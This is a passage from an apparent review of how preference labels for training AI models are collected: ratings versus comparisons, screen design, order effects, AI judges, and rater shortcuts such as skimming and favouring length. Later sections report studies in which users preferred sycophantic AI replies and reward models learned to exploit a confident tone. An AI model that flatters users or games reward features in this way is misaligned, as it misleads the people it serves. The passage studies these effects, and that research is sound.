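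The change from choices to numbers can't be the only reason ratings and comparisons disagree. In a further check, annotators scored both answers in a pair side by side, again from 1 to 7. These scores disagreed with the scores given to each answer separately on 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing the answers together may change what people notice, but ordinary noise could also produce this disagreement.

Bansal and colleagues think people attend to different qualities when scoring answers than when comparing them. According to their abstract, people scoring answers favour density, while people comparing them favour accuracy. But in the example they discuss most fully, the people comparing chose the denser answer and the people scoring penalised it. Different people also did the scoring and the comparing, which alone can cause many mismatches. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that crowdworkers and screened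 experts often disagreed about the same pairs, even though both groups' labels put the six models in the same order.

### Which trained model wins

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and judges evaluated the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people compared the answers, the picks of the model trained on comparisons beat DaVinci-003's answers 45.1% of the time, while those of the model trained on scores did so 39.2% of the time. When people scored the answers instead, this lead disappeared.

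The table gives the lead of the model trained on comparisons, in percentage points. The last two rows come from a repeat with smaller reward models:

| Judge and training | Judge compares | Judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| People | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| GPT-3.5, with scores converted to comparisons before training | +2.3 | −4.0 |

In the last row, both reward models used the same training loss, so the difference must come from the labels. The reversal is clearer in the GPT-3.5 results than in the human ones, but GPT-3.5 also supplied the training labels, so each reward model could have learned quirks that GPT-3.5 shows in only one format. The human results avoid this problem, but a win rate based on 553 instructions has a margin of error of about 4 points, so people's scores amount to a near tie, not a win for the model trained on scores. Even so, a developer who tests a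 model in the format used to train it may overestimate the improvement.

### Later comparisons

The disagreement has persisted in AI judges, though at lower rates. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that scores on a 5-point scale conflicted with comparisons on 23% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Like Bansal and colleagues, they counted a pair as a conflict when only one format gave a tie. The two studies used different answers, so the lower rates don't show that judges have improved.

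Wang and colleagues then had the judges score on a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. Conflicts fell to 15%, 23% and 29%. Coarse scales therefore probably caused some of the conflicts, but averaging also removes noise, so only part of the drop is due to the finer scale.

The best evidence that features carry different weight in ratings and comparisons also comes from AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer a judge had rejected and rewrote it to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing the facts. This reversed about 35% of verdicts in comparisons but only 9% in ratings. The study had no neutral rewrite to show how many of these reversals were noise.

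Scores might also be less affected by such tricks because the judge gives nearly every answer the same number. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, scores tied in 85–93% of cases and comparisons in only 2–7%. But Tripathi and colleagues also tested answers that broke some of the instructions. Scores still identified the better answer when the worse one sounded assertive, while comparisons became much less accurate. For these judges, scores were the safer way to check whether an answer followed instructions.

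Comparisons have done better than ratings in studies with human experts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge legal documents that an AI model had written at three intended levels of quality. When comparing documents, the lawyers preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Their scores on a detailed rubric ranked it higher only 54.2% of the time, and scoring took more than twice as long. Higher-quality documents also tended to be longer, and in a follow-up that reversed which document was longer, length accounted for about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. If that share held throughout, comparisons would have reached only about 56% without the effect of length, little better than the rubric. But Yang and colleagues caution that thorough legal work may need more words.

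In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts score and compare Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they came from scores (0.70). This suggests that people use number scales differently, but it doesn't measure how often experts' scores contradict their own choices. The lawyers' data can't show this either, because they never judged the same task in both formats. For people judging chatbot answers, the evidence of direct mismatches still comes mainly from the 500 pairs from 2023.

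### Separating ties, noise and real reversals

A developer can learn why ratings and comparisons give different orders by having the same raters score and compare the same answers, then repeat both tasks in later sessions.

Scoring answers again on a finer scale can help explain why a rater gave them equal scores but preferred one in a direct comparison. Suppose a rater did this for 100 pairs using a 7-point scale, then scored the same pairs out of 100. If the new scores favour the chosen answer in about 80 pairs, the old scale was too coarse. If they split evenly, the rater probably had no clear preference when scoring. If they favour the rejected answer in about 80 pairs, ratings and comparisons really do conflict.

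The developer also needs to decide in advance how to count ties, because this alone can change the result. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that language models endorse in the abstract with their choices in specific situations. The two matched much better when neutral answers were allowed on the abstract questions, but allowing them in the specific choices pushed the correlation for many models to zero or below.

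Ratings and comparisons both need to be repeated because both are noisy. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had AI judges score the same answer ten times, and at least a fifth of the scores differed from the judge's most common score. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, report that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep the same preference in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. People failed to keep the same preference in about a third of pairs on complex tasks.

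Suppose a rater picks answer A with probability p in a comparison, and scores it higher with probability q. Leaving ties aside, the retest formula p² + (1 − p)² gives the chance that two comparisons agree, and the same formula with q gives the chance for two sets of scores. A comparison and a set of scores agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose a rater favours one answer with probability p = 0.85 when comparing the pair directly, and scores it higher with probability q = 0.75. Repeated comparisons then agree 74.5% of the time, repeated scores agree 62.5% of the time, and a comparison agrees with the scores 67.5% of the time. The two formats therefore disagree on almost a third of pairs through noise alone. If the rater's scores instead favour the other answer, so that q is 0.25, the repeat rates stay the same but agreement between the formats falls to 32.5%. If this happened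 on one pair in five, overall agreement would be 60.5% instead of 67.5%. About 1,000 pairs would be enough to detect that difference.

Real pairs of answers vary in how hard they are to judge, which can lower agreement between formats somewhat even without reversals. The developer should therefore collect new judgments, in both formats, on the pairs that seem reversed. If the first mismatch was noise, the new ratings and comparisons will usually favour the same answer, but a real reversal will keep appearing.

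Some mismatches between ratings and comparisons may matter little. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs account for much of AI judges' inconsistency but often matter least for ranking models. Reversals are more worrying when one feature, such as a confident tone, causes them across many pairs, because the model can then learn to exploit that feature. To test for such a feature, the developer could add it to one answer in each pair without changing the content, then check whether the scores and the comparisons move by different amounts.

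## Whether the design of the labelling screen changes the trained model

After choosing between scores and comparisons, a developer still has to decide how to word the question, how many questions to put on a screen, and what order to show the items in. Survey methodologists call the combination of instructions, screens, questions and answer options an instrument. If the instrument affects the labels, it may also affect a model trained on them.

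Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argue that collecting labels is much like running a web survey, and that AI developers could borrow from survey practice. In the standard account, answering a survey question involves understanding it, recalling relevant information, combining that information into a judgment, and fitting the judgment to the options offered. Each step can go wrong on a preference screen. A rater may read "helpful" differently from the developer, overlook an error in a long answer, give up on weighing accuracy against tone, or find no button that matches their verdict. Answers about opinions are more prone to these problems than answers about facts, because people often construct their opinions from cues on the screen.

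Eckman and colleagues also note that a survey estimates what a population thinks, while labels are used to train a model to predict labels for items nobody has judged. A change in the labels therefore doesn't have to produce an equal change in the model.

### Five screens for the same tweets

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested both steps. Their title is their term for the effect of collection methods on labels and on the models trained on them. They recruited 917 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five screen designs. Every design covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three raters per tweet, and each rater labelled up to 50. All the raters read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language. These are the shares of labels that marked each:

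| Design | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

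The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both categories together may have led them to distinguish the two more sharply. The hate speech box also came first, and the study had no version with the boxes reversed, so it can't separate these explanations. In the last two designs, raters flagged more tweets for whichever category they judged first, which is consistent with fatigue.

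Some of the differences are better supported than others. Kern and colleagues report a t-value of 5.93 for the gap between 29.6% and 28.2%. But with about 9,000 labels per design, the standard error is 0.7 points and the t-value only about 2, even if every label is treated as independent, and labels from the same rater are not. Under the same assumption, the gap between 26.8% and 33.5% is almost ten times its standard error, so it is much harder to dismiss as chance.

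The researchers then trained separate classifiers on each design's labels, using BERT, an older and much smaller language model than today's chatbots. They tested the classifiers on 750 tweets left out of training. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 0 at chance and 1 when agreement is perfect:

| | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between labels from different designs | 0.63–0.74 | 0.48–0.60 |
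| Agreement between predictions from different designs | 0.68–0.90 | 0.75–0.84 |
| Balanced accuracy on labels from all designs | 77–80% | 68–70% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on tweets that raters flagged and its accuracy on tweets they didn't flag. For hate speech, the average agreement across pairs of designs was 0.53 between the raters' labels and 0.79 between the predictions of classifiers trained on those labels.

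### What training smooths away

Much of the disagreement between the labels probably arose because different people rated the tweets on each screen. Suppose 30% of raters would flag a tweet on one screen and 40% on another. A majority of three raters then flags it with probability 0.22 on the first screen and 0.35 on the second, so the two majority labels differ 42% of the time. But two separate panels using the first screen would also differ 34% of the time, because they contain different people. Kern and colleagues compared panels across designs but not within one, so their agreement figures for labels combine the effect of the screen with chance differences between panels. Training a classifier on thousands of labels averages out much of this chance variation.

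A classifier's cut-off can also hide a real effect of the screen. Classifiers that learned the two rates exactly would score this tweet at 0.3 and 0.4. Both scores are below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so both classifiers would label the tweet as not hate speech, even though the screen changed what they learned. Reinforcement learning uses a reward model's score directly, with no cut-off, so high agreement between classifiers' predictions is weak evidence that the screen would not affect reward models.

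The accuracy figures don't show which screen is best. Eckman and colleagues cite the study as a clear case in which splitting a task across two screens improved the training data. The results for offensive language give this some support, because the classifier trained on single-screen labels had the lowest accuracy on every design's test labels, including those from its own design. For hate speech, the ranking of the classifiers depends on the measure. All the test labels also came from the same kind of raters, so a higher score means better agreement with other raters, who could make the same mistakes. Kern and colleagues conclude that none of the five designs is clearly superior, and suggest using several in the same project so that no single one shapes all the data.

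### The order of the items

Raters also react to what they have just seen. A very hateful post can make the next one seem mild. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found in three datasets that labels depended partly on the preceding item, and that a poor item could push the next score up or down. A 2024 study led by Jacob Beck found that raters flagged fewer tweets as hateful or offensive as a session went on. Eckman and colleagues, two of whom worked on that study, say its design could not show why. The raters may have tired, grown used to the language, or become stricter about what met the definitions.

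Suppose the share of flagged tweets falls from 35% at the start of a session to 25% at the end. If everyone sees the tweets in the same order, the last ones get flagged less often than they would have at the start, and adding raters would not correct this. If each rater sees a different random order, every tweet gets flagged about 30% of the time. The drift continues, but it adds noise instead of biasing the labels of particular tweets. Random order can't be combined with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the next items based on which labels would most improve the model.

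This drift affects comparisons less, because the rater judges both answers in the same mood. But an earlier pair can still change what the rater looks for. A rater who has just caught an invented citation may check the next two answers for citations and pay less attention to their tone.

### AI annotators

Task design also affects AI judges. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models, including GPT-5.4 but no Claude or Gemini model. The 12 task designs varied whether the model judged the two categories separately or together (and if together, in which order), whether it received tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether it also had to state its confidence. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design.

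The median kappa was 0.91 when a model repeated the same design and 0.76 when the design changed. A developer who checks an AI judge only by running the same prompt again will therefore overestimate how stable its labels are. Putting tweets in batches lowered the share labelled offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points. Batching raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so a correction that works for one model could make another model's labels worse.

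The choice of model mattered even more for hate speech, where average rates ranged from 18.6% for GPT-5.4 to 39.8% for GPT-4o-mini. Confidence scores didn't solve the problem, because they matched how often a model would agree with itself much better than how often people would agree with it.

The models seem more sensitive to task design than people are. Excluding designs with a question about confidence, the standard deviation of the hate speech rate across designs was 5.1 points for the models and 2.7 points for the human raters in the 2023 study. But the two sets of designs differed, and the human raters did not judge tweets in batches.

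Putting both categories together also had opposite effects on people and models, lowering the share of tweets called offensive by about 6 points for people and raising it by 1 to 3 points for models. Reiter and colleagues conclude that tests on people can't predict how a particular model will react. That conclusion is sensible, but the answer format may explain part of the contrast. People ticked whichever boxes applied, while the models had to answer yes or no for each category.

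### Teaching raters the formula

If the instrument affects the answers anyway, a developer could design it to produce answers that the training algorithm will interpret correctly. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple game where a vehicle moves around a grid. Participants learned the scoring rules. On ordinary road, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50. They then compared short clips of the vehicle's movements.

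Training algorithms usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the number of points earned during the clip. Another assumption is that people prefer the clip with the lower regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible play:

regret = best total from the start − (points in the clip + best total from the end).

Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from the destination, so the best possible total is 40. In one clip it makes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin on the last. It earns −2 and can still earn 37, so the regret is 40 − (−2 + 37) = 5. In the other clip it makes three moves towards the destination. It earns −3 and can still earn 43, so the regret is 0. The first clip has the higher partial return, but the second has the lower regret. If a person chooses the second clip because it shows better driving,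 an algorithm that assumes people choose by partial return will misinterpret the choice.

The researchers tried three ways to bring people's choices closer to one assumption or the other:

- **Displaying the numbers.** When the screen showed each clip's partial return or regret, choices moved towards the displayed measure, although nobody had told participants to use it. Real labelling projects can't do this, because they don't know the true reward.
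- **Teaching the measure.** People who learned to calculate partial return or regret gave answers that fitted it better. When they moved on to a different game, the effect persisted for partial return but not for regret, which is harder to work out.
- **Changing the question.** The standard question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly towards partial return (p < 0.05), while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect.

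In a version of the game with random events, neither new question produced a significant shift in the intended direction. One significantly moved people towards a measure it was not designed to promote.

After exclusions, the experiments on teaching and wording had only nine or ten people per group. In the main wording experiment, 33 of 60 people failed the checks on attention or understanding. In the first teaching experiment, the checks removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned regret, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable. The significance tests also seem to treat each person's 50 or so answers as independent, which makes small effects look more certain than they are.

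### Better measurement or a manufactured answer?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people express their preferences without changing what they want. The claim is reasonable in the game, because everyone had learned the same goal. The researchers could also check the result by testing whether the reward learned from people's choices led to good play.

Teaching people partial return made their choices fit the assumption better but did not make those choices better training data, since the reward learned from them led to comparatively poor play. The researchers attribute the poor play to a technical limitation of learning from partial returns, not to the participants.

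A chatbot developer has no known goal to check the labels against. If the developer told raters always to pick the longer answer, the labels would be very consistent and a reward model could predict them almost perfectly, but they wouldn't reflect the raters' judgement of quality. High agreement between raters and a good reward model fit therefore can't show that a new instruction has made the labels a better measure of quality.

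If "better" could mean more accurate or more pleasant, telling raters which one to judge removes an ambiguity but leaves the judging to them. Telling them how much accuracy to trade for pleasantness gives them part of the answer. In Coyne's terms, the second kind of instruction suits a developer who wants raters to extend its own judgment, but it defeats the purpose of labels meant to show what the public prefers.

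A screen can also supply answers without any instruction. In a robotics study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animations with the task's own score displayed above them. The score was there to help with ambiguous pairs, and the researchers asked volunteers to avoid calling a pair equal. In some comparisons most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring motion, apparently because the other looked clumsy, so they were not simply copying the score. But when they couldn't decide, the display encouraged them to choose the higher-scoring motion, and those labels may record the score instead of a human preference.

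### The gap between classifiers and reward models

Most of this evidence comes from a game or from classifiers that judge one tweet at a time. Reiter and colleagues didn't train any models on their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears when people judge single chatbot answers. This difference could matter more for long conversations and multi-step tasks, where a rater might have to compare a run that has fixed three small bugs with one that has found the cause of the main failure but fixed nothing yet.

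The closest evidence on reward models comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project by the company Skywork AI. The same annotators checked three similar sets of preference pairs, each with different help. The researchers added each checked set to the training data of a reward model that had an average score of 71.0 on standard tests:

| What annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
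| Also guidelines and a description of the task and of what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and leading language models | 74.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.7-point gain from the guidelines and descriptions could therefore come mostly from the pairs, but the gain from the tools is too large to explain this way. Tools give annotators information that a change of layout could not, so that gain is evidence about labelling conditions more than about the screen. Some of it may also come from labels that follow the language models' judgments.

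None of these experiments varied only the wording or layout of a preference screen and then trained a reward model on each version. The effect might be small if a screen only makes raters harsher on everything, but large if it shifts their choices towards a particular feature. Suppose 60% of raters choose the more cautious of two answers on one screen and 67% do so on another, a difference about as large as that between the highest and lowest hate speech rates in the 2023 study. The learned reward gap between the two answers is 0.41 for the first screen and 0.71 for the second. If 10% of the starting model's answers are cautious, training at β = 5 (as in the earlier flattery example) raises that share to 46% with the first reward model and 79% with the second.

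A developer could test whether the screen's design matters by randomly assigning raters to one of two screens showing the same pairs, randomly splitting each screen's raters in half, and training a reward model on the labels from each of the four groups. If models from different screens disagree about new answers no more than models from the same screen do, the choice of screen hardly matters. The tweet study lacked this same-screen baseline.

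### Designing the screen

Developers can take the precautions that survey researchers use before that experiment is done. Eckman and colleagues recommend testing the instrument before collecting data at scale. Survey teams interview a few people about how they understand each question, revise the wording, and then run a small launch to see how long people take and how often they answer "don't know". For a preference screen, a developer could ask ten raters what they took "helpful" to mean. If three judged the warmth of the answer and seven judged its accuracy, the question needs rewriting before the developer collects 100,000 labels.

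Instructions should be plain enough for a 13- or 14-year-old to read, and any definition should appear in the question itself, because survey respondents seldom click on links or read separate instructions. Examples help when they remind people of cases they would have overlooked, but raters can rely on them too heavily. These recommendations come from research on surveys, and in 2024 Eckman and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether plainer wording or a lower reading level improves labels. The recommendations are still worth adopting because they take little effort to follow.

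Showing raters a suggested label saves time, but people tend to accept suggestions they should have corrected. A developer who wants independent judgments should hide any score or AI verdict until the rater has answered.

A "don't know" option may do less harm than its critics fear. In a 2022 experiment, half of the labellers had this option, but fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. They were labelling tweets, though, and raters comparing two long answers might use the option more.

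Randomizing the order and using several versions of the screen are also inexpensive, since software can assign both. The developer has to record which version each label came from to be able to check later whether the versions gave different results.

Finally, developers should publish their screens and instructions. Outsiders who can't see what raters saw can't repeat the collection or test whether another wording would have changed the labels. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examined OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and judged that current disclosure is too limited for outsiders to evaluate whose values the deployed systems reflect.

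Some research teams already publish their guidelines for raters and show the labelling screen. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) includes both. Its raters imagine that they asked the question, skim the document both answers draw on, highlight passages in each answer and give reasons, and then choose between the answers. Because this sequence is public, another team could have raters choose first and highlight afterwards to see whether their choices change.

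## Shortcuts raters take when judging long answers

Comparing two long answers takes effort, even on a well-designed screen. A rater can avoid most of that effort by skimming both and picking the one that looks better. This is a form of satisficing, settling for an acceptable choice to save the work of finding the best one. Herbert Simon coined the term in the 1950s. In 1991, Jon Krosnick applied it to surveys and argued that satisficing becomes more likely as a task gets harder and as people's ability or motivation falls. Ghafouri and colleagues add that time pressure may lead raters to rely on superficial features.

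### Survey shortcuts and their counterparts

Some respondents agree with whatever a survey proposes, a habit called yea-saying. In a contingent valuation survey about a clean-up, they vote yes at any price, which raises the estimate of its value. Researchers check for this by seeing whether many people still vote yes at a price that hardly anyone would pay. They can also add an answer that supports the clean-up but rejects the price, as Russell Blamey and colleagues did in 1999. If yes votes then fall, some people had probably voted yes only to show support. The question "which answer is better?" proposes nothing to agree with, so yea-saying has no exact counterpart in feedback data. The closest risk is that raters will accept a suggested label shown on their screen.

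Other respondents ignore some of the attributes on a choice card, a habit economists call attribute non-attendance. Suppose half the people in the river survey ignore the cost. The average weight on each dollar falls from 0.02 to about 0.01, and the estimated value of safe swimming doubles to about $150, although nobody values it more. To detect this, researchers ask people what they ignored, track their eye movements, or fit models in which some people give an attribute no weight. But people who say they ignored the cost often choose as if it mattered a little, and someone who gives swimming no weight may have read about it and not cared because they can't swim. Raters also ignore an attribute when they judge an answer's tone and layout without checking its facts.

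Choosing the status quo on every card also saves effort. Researchers count the people who do this and ask them why, because someone who can't afford any plan gives the same answers as someone who isn't reading. They can also vary how complicated the cards are. Peter Boxall and colleagues found in 2009 that people chose the status quo more often when the cards were more complex, although the complexity didn't make the status quo itself any better.

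When raters compare two new chatbot answers, neither is the status quo, but a lazy rater could still always pick the one on the left. On average, people don't seem to favour either side. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes in *What Wins a Vote?* from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare anonymous models, and the first model won 49.94% of them. This average could still hide a few people who always pick the left answer and a few who always pick the right.

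### How much of each answer raters read

The most direct evidence on skipping comes from PreferRead, a dataset that de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) present in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They tracked mouse movements as a substitute for eye movements. The screen blurred all the text, and raters moved the pointer over words to reveal them. Each of the 300 online workers compared 10 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and three workers judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

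Raters paused on 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of the words in the prompts. They didn't necessarily miss the rest, because people normally pass over words such as "a" and "the". But they skipped more towards the end of an answer, especially in answers they rejected. The paper reports an average of about 22 skipped words in rejected answers and 16 in chosen ones. It must be using a stricter definition of skipping for these averages, since the 45% of words that raters didn't pause on would be about 60 words in a typical answer.

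Raters may have stopped reading a rejected answer because they could already see it was worse. They may also have rejected answers whose best parts they never reached, and the recordings can't show which happened.

Raters re-read something in 54% of trials. They re-read the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while switching back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. Difficult pairs could explain the link between switching and disagreement, since they make people hesitate and also divide opinion.

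Raters who agreed had paused on 58% of the words, and raters who disagreed had paused on 57%. De Langis and colleagues infer that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the labels. However, two raters who both stop reading halfway can agree and still miss an invented drug dose in the last paragraph. A better test would plant an error near the start of some answers and near the end of others. If raters reject the answers with early errors much more often, skimming is affecting the labels.

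Skipping may be more common with today's longer answers. The study left out the longest tenth of its items, and the remaining answers averaged about 136 words. The median answer on Compar:IA is 691 tokens (words or parts of words), which is probably more than three times as long. But revealing text with a mouse is slow, which may have made people skip more than they normally would.

### Length, formatting and citations

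Early experiments suggested that length could outweigh accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 50 or 100 words, with various planted errors in some answers. Crowd workers rated 100-word answers with about three major errors above correct 50-word answers. Their ratings imply that they would pick the longer, wrong answer 58% of the time. Some errors were glaring, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Twenty raters with more education favoured the short correct answers, but they judged only 200 pairs in total.

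Recent studies find length effects of very different sizes. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Neither figure shows how much raters favor length itself, because longer answers may also be better.

Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for which model wrote each answer and for other features of its style. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other then had 8% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even chance into 52%. The same difference raised the odds by 11% for bold text and by 17% for variety of vocabulary. Extra length raised the odds by 45% among short answers but by only 6% among long ones. This fits the idea that people want complete answers, since extra text probably adds less to an answer that is already long.

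Yang and colleagues tested length more directly in the follow-up described earlier by making the weaker legal document in each pair the longer one. Across 300 pairs judged by 12 of the lawyers, the share of choices favouring the better document fell from 70% to 44%, though part of that drop may reflect useful analysis in the added text.

Citations give a clearer sign of whether raters check what they read. On *Search Arena* (2025), irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances of being preferred almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). On *SciArena* (2025), where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, supporting citations helped and irrelevant ones hurt. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges preferred fewer but more varied citations, and penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference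 list, which raters can spot without opening any sources. Raters may rely less on appearances when they are experts or when checking is easy, though these studies also differ in other ways.

### Confidence and agreement with the user

A confident tone can also discourage checking. In 2024 Tom Hosking and colleagues generated answers that varied in assertiveness and found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern to other languages. But people may rely on a confident answer without preferring it to a cautious one. The experiment described earlier, in which assertive rewrites reversed verdicts, used AI judges, so the evidence that confidence sways human preference labels is weaker than the evidence that length does.

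Two more papers give evidence that people like being agreed with. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic system got 54.6% of the choices. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

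Extra flattery may do little to raise ratings, however. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of a model. People found the version told to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the two deliberately sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary model, even though the more extreme one scored 9% on a test of truthfulness under pressure and the ordinary model scored 60%. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences.

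How much of this shows up in training data depends on the dataset. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how strongly answers agreed with the user. Raters chose the answer that agreed more 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and Arena votes, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

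Some of this preference is harmless, because agreeing is correct when the user is right, but it is worrying when the user is wrong. In Arena votes on invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points. The margin was 3 points in Anthropic's data and −2 points in Community Alignment. The Arena result fits the conjecture that people who write prompts reward agreement with their own mistakes, but the datasets also contain different questions and answers, which could explain the contrast.

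### Fatigue and distressing work

Raters may take more shortcuts as a project goes on. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches, clearly for two students and less consistently for the third. Agreement between the students, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

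Tired students may have repeated labels without thinking, but a change in the tweets could also lengthen the runs. If labels come in random order, the average run length is

1/(1 − sum of the squared label shares).

With three equally common labels, this gives 1.5. If one label makes up 60% and the others 20% each, it gives 1.8. A batch with more neutral tweets could therefore produce a similar increase. To rule this out, the researchers could shuffle each student's labels within a batch and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

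The students also worked faster over time, but their speed was about the same on tweets they agreed about and tweets they didn't. The time between their labels predicted agreement better than their speed did. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches were also more spread out in time, so the study can't fully separate the effects of fatigue and scheduling.

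These were sentiment labels, and runs of the same choice would be easier to interpret in preference data. If software randomly decides which answer goes on the left, an attentive rater's runs of "left" or "right" should average 2, however good the answers are. Much longer runs would strongly suggest that the rater is taking a shortcut.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that prolonged strain from distressing work may change which answers raters reward, for example by making immediate emotional validation more attractive. Workers who also label harmful content could carry that strain into comparisons of ordinary answers. The paper outlines predictions and a pilot study, but nobody has yet tested the hypothesis. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than preference labelling.

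### Separating taste from shortcuts

Models of rater effort, such as the one in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, treat carelessness as random, so they can miss shortcuts. Raters who skim see the same headings, bold text and difference in length, so their errors tend to favour the same answers, and averaging their labels doesn't remove those errors. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving less weight to labels where a bias is likely. This would help only if the labels that keep their full weight don't contain the same bias.

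A developer could reply that style is part of what people want. Headings and bold text can help readers find what matters, and Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which such signals improved learning. They also tested whether adjusting for formatting brings Compar:IA's ranking closer to measures of capability, and found no detectable improvement. For 38 models on one broad index, the correlation was 0.72 before the adjustment and 0.70 after. This doesn't show that formatting should influence the ranking as much as it does, because capability tests don't measure how clear an answer is.

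Zilinskas and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies formatting while keeping the content fixed. This would show whether raters vote for answers with bold text more often, but not why. They may like bold text, or they may use it as a substitute for reading. To find out which, a researcher could also vary how much of each answer people read.

Suppose raters compare a plain answer with a formatted one. In half the pairs the content is identical, and in the other half the formatted answer has a serious, recognisable error in its last paragraph. Half the raters judge as usual, while the rest must first answer a question about the last paragraph of each answer. The table gives invented percentages of raters who choose the formatted answer:

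| | Judge as usual | Answer questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Taste, identical content | 65% | 65% |
| Taste, error in formatted answer | 20% | 20% |
| Shortcut, identical content | 65% | 52% |
| Shortcut, error in formatted answer | 55% | 20% |

If raters simply like formatting, formatted answers should keep their advantage after careful reading, and raters should notice the error with or without formatting. If raters use formatting as a shortcut, most of that advantage should disappear once they have read both answers. The results would probably fall somewhere in between, and the developer could use them to estimate how much of the preference for formatting to keep.

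This test would work less well for flattery. A rater can read every word of an answer, learn that it is wrong, and still prefer it because it is agreeable. The label would then record a real preference, and the developer would have to decide whether to train on it.

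## Whether it matters that nothing depends on the answer

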